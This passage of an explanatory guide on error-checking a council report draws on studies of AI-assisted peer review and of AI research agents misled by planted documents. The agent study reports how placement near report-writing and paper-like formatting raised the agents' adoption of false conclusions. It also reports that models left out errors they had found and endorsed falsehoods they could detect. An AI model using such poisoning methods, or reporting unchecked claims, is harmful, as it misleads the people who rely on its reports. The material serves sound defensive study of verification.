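The AAAI conference, a major meeting of AI researchers, has tried some of these steps on a large scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received an AI review alongside the human ones. GPT-5 generated all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

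The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered its overall argument ("story"), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code in the experiments and correctness stages and search the web for related work in the significance stage. It then combined the findings into a draft review, checked that draft against the paper for faults, and revised it.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

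| Type of planted error | Extra tool in the matching stage | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | None | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | None | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Experiments | Code | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | Code | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | Web search | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

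The increase from 43 to 64 per cent is substantial, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the tools, because the system also gave the model narrower tasks and more chances to find each error. The table suggests that the narrower tasks mattered a great deal. The largest gain was for errors in the story, where the corresponding stage had no extra tool. The correctness stage could run code, but on its own it beat the single prompt by only eight points, which could be chance (p = 0.058).

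In the significance results, the stage with web search found 53.2 per cent of the errors, but the final review mentioned only 44.8 per cent. The model had left some of the errors it found out of its summary. A council that combines reviews should therefore keep the full list of findings from each check, even if it also wants a readable summary.

These figures measure only recall. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. A false positive from a search is still easier to settle than one from memory, provided the reviewer includes the source.

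Biswas and colleagues ran 100 of the system's reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's citation checker. It labelled two citations as fake, but one was real and the other was a real paper credited to the wrong venue. A model that searches for its references can evidently avoid inventing them. The check didn't cover whether each source supported the point it was cited for.

### When the source is wrong too

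The October date might have come from outdated guidance that is still online. A reviewer who searches for the date could find the same guidance and report that an outside source confirms the draft.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how AI research agents respond to credible-looking documents that are wrong. These agents search the web repeatedly, collect notes and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They placed one or more of these documents among the agent's search results, then checked whether the final report endorsed the conclusion rather than just mentioning or refuting it.

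They ran two open-source programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. The table shows the average over the six combinations.

| What the agent encountered | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 0% |
| One misleading document | 54.7% |
| Three | 61.0% |
| Five | 58.3% |
| Misleading material at the start of research | 40.5% |
| Misleading material during research | 44.2% |
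| Misleading material just before writing the report | 85.5% |

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the conclusion in 27 per cent of reports with one document and 54 per cent with three. The conclusion's position in the search results made almost no difference to the open-source agents, but its format did. They adopted it 61.0 per cent of the time when it was presented as a research paper and 37.5 per cent when it was presented as a social media post.

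The rates apply only when an agent's search results include a misleading document, so they don't measure how many AI research reports are wrong overall. If one search in 50 returned such a document, an adoption rate of 55 per cent would affect about one report in 90. But if most web pages on a question repeated the same mistake, an agent could hardly avoid encountering it.

Five models with web search, including the three that ran in DeerFlow and WebThinker, had all judged these documents misleading. This shows that models may let a falsehood into a report they are writing even if they can detect it when asked to check. Models may not always recognise a bad source, since Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents on which all five agreed. Still, the result supports giving the check to someone with no other task.

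DeerFlow's agents adopted the falsehood between 60 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Telling them to treat every finding as unverified until they had corroborated it lowered the rate to between 37 and 57 per cent. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20 and 58 per cent. The second agent used the same search results, including the misleading documents, so for some models it presumably found the falsehood again and took it as confirmation.

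For the council, this means choosing the source before searching. The start date of a law should come from the law itself, the growth rate from the census office, and the number of buildings from the council's own register. Three websites that copied the same guidance count as one source. The jump to 85.5 per cent is also a reason to avoid adding evidence shortly before release, or to check late additions as thoroughly as early ones. Deloitte's false citations were also introduced shortly before release, although its tools were formatting references rather than doing research.

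Some claims, such as a forecast of pupil numbers in ten years, can't be checked against an original source. For a forecast, the report should give the assumptions behind it and show how the result changes if they are wrong. Original sources can also be wrong or out of date. A census can miss people, and Parliament can amend a law after the officer has read it, so the record should include the date of the check.

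### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose that, after these checks, one reviewer finds 20 errors in the report, another finds 18, and 15 are common to both. Together they have found 20 + 18 − 15 = 23. Capture-recapture, the method that ecologists use for fish, puts the total at

20 × 18 / 15 = 24,

which leaves one error undiscovered.

Releasing the report on the basis of that figure would be a mistake. If the report contained 40 errors, independent reviewers who found 20 and 18 would have about 20 × 18 / 40 = 9 in common. An overlap of 15 could mean that there are only 24 errors. It could equally mean that there are 40 and that both reviewers tend to notice the same ones, in which case 17 remain. The three counts are the same in both cases, so the council can't use them to determine which is true. Since reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is usually too low, and the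 council should treat it as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks mainly at figures and the other at omissions, they may share only three findings, and the formula gives 120 errors. False positives also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same one. The method works best when both reviewers had the same task and someone removes the wrong findings before applying the formula.

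Planting known errors gives a second estimate. Before the review, an officer adds ten errors to a copy of the report and keeps a list of them. If the two reviewers find eight of the ten, their combined recall is about 80 per cent. They also found 23 real errors, so the estimated total is

23 × 10 / 8 ≈ 29,

which leaves about six. Unlike capture-recapture, this doesn't assume that the reviewers miss errors independently, because it measures directly what the two of them miss together.

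Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Finding eight of ten is consistent with a true recall of 44 to 97 per cent, so the total could be from 24 to 52. More importantly, the estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Planted errors can be easier to find, as Litvak's first set was, and nobody can plant an error that they believe to be true.

The council can make the test more realistic by carrying a planted false premise through the whole report. It could take an old report whose facts an officer has verified, change the growth rate from 2 to 12 per cent, and recalculate the forecast, the classrooms and the budget to match, so that no contradiction reveals the error. The council should also count each type of error separately. Reviewers who find eight out of ten planted errors might have caught all six slips and both invented references but neither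 of the two false premises. Their overall recall of 80 per cent would not measure how well they catch the most damaging errors.

### Criteria for release

Both estimates can help the council decide whether to keep looking, but a low number isn't enough to justify release. Nor is agreement among the reviewers, since a shared error produces agreement. The council could release the report when it meets these conditions:

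- For every claim on which other statements depend, a named person has opened a suitable source and recorded the passage. If no source settles the claim, the report describes it as uncertain and explains what would change if it were wrong.
- Wherever the draft differed from the answer of someone who hadn't seen it, evidence settled the difference and not a vote.
- The references exist and support the sentences that cite them, and the calculations give the same results when someone reruns them from checked figures.
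- Someone has compared the report with a list of required contents that they didn't take from the report.
- Someone has checked every change since the last review, including changes to the formatting of references.
- The same process has recently caught false premises that the council planted in other reports.

The council can publish the report with an objection unresolved if nothing important depends on it. For example, a reviewer might still think the tone is too cautious. But if all five reviewers have approved the October date and none has checked it against the law, the report isn't ready.
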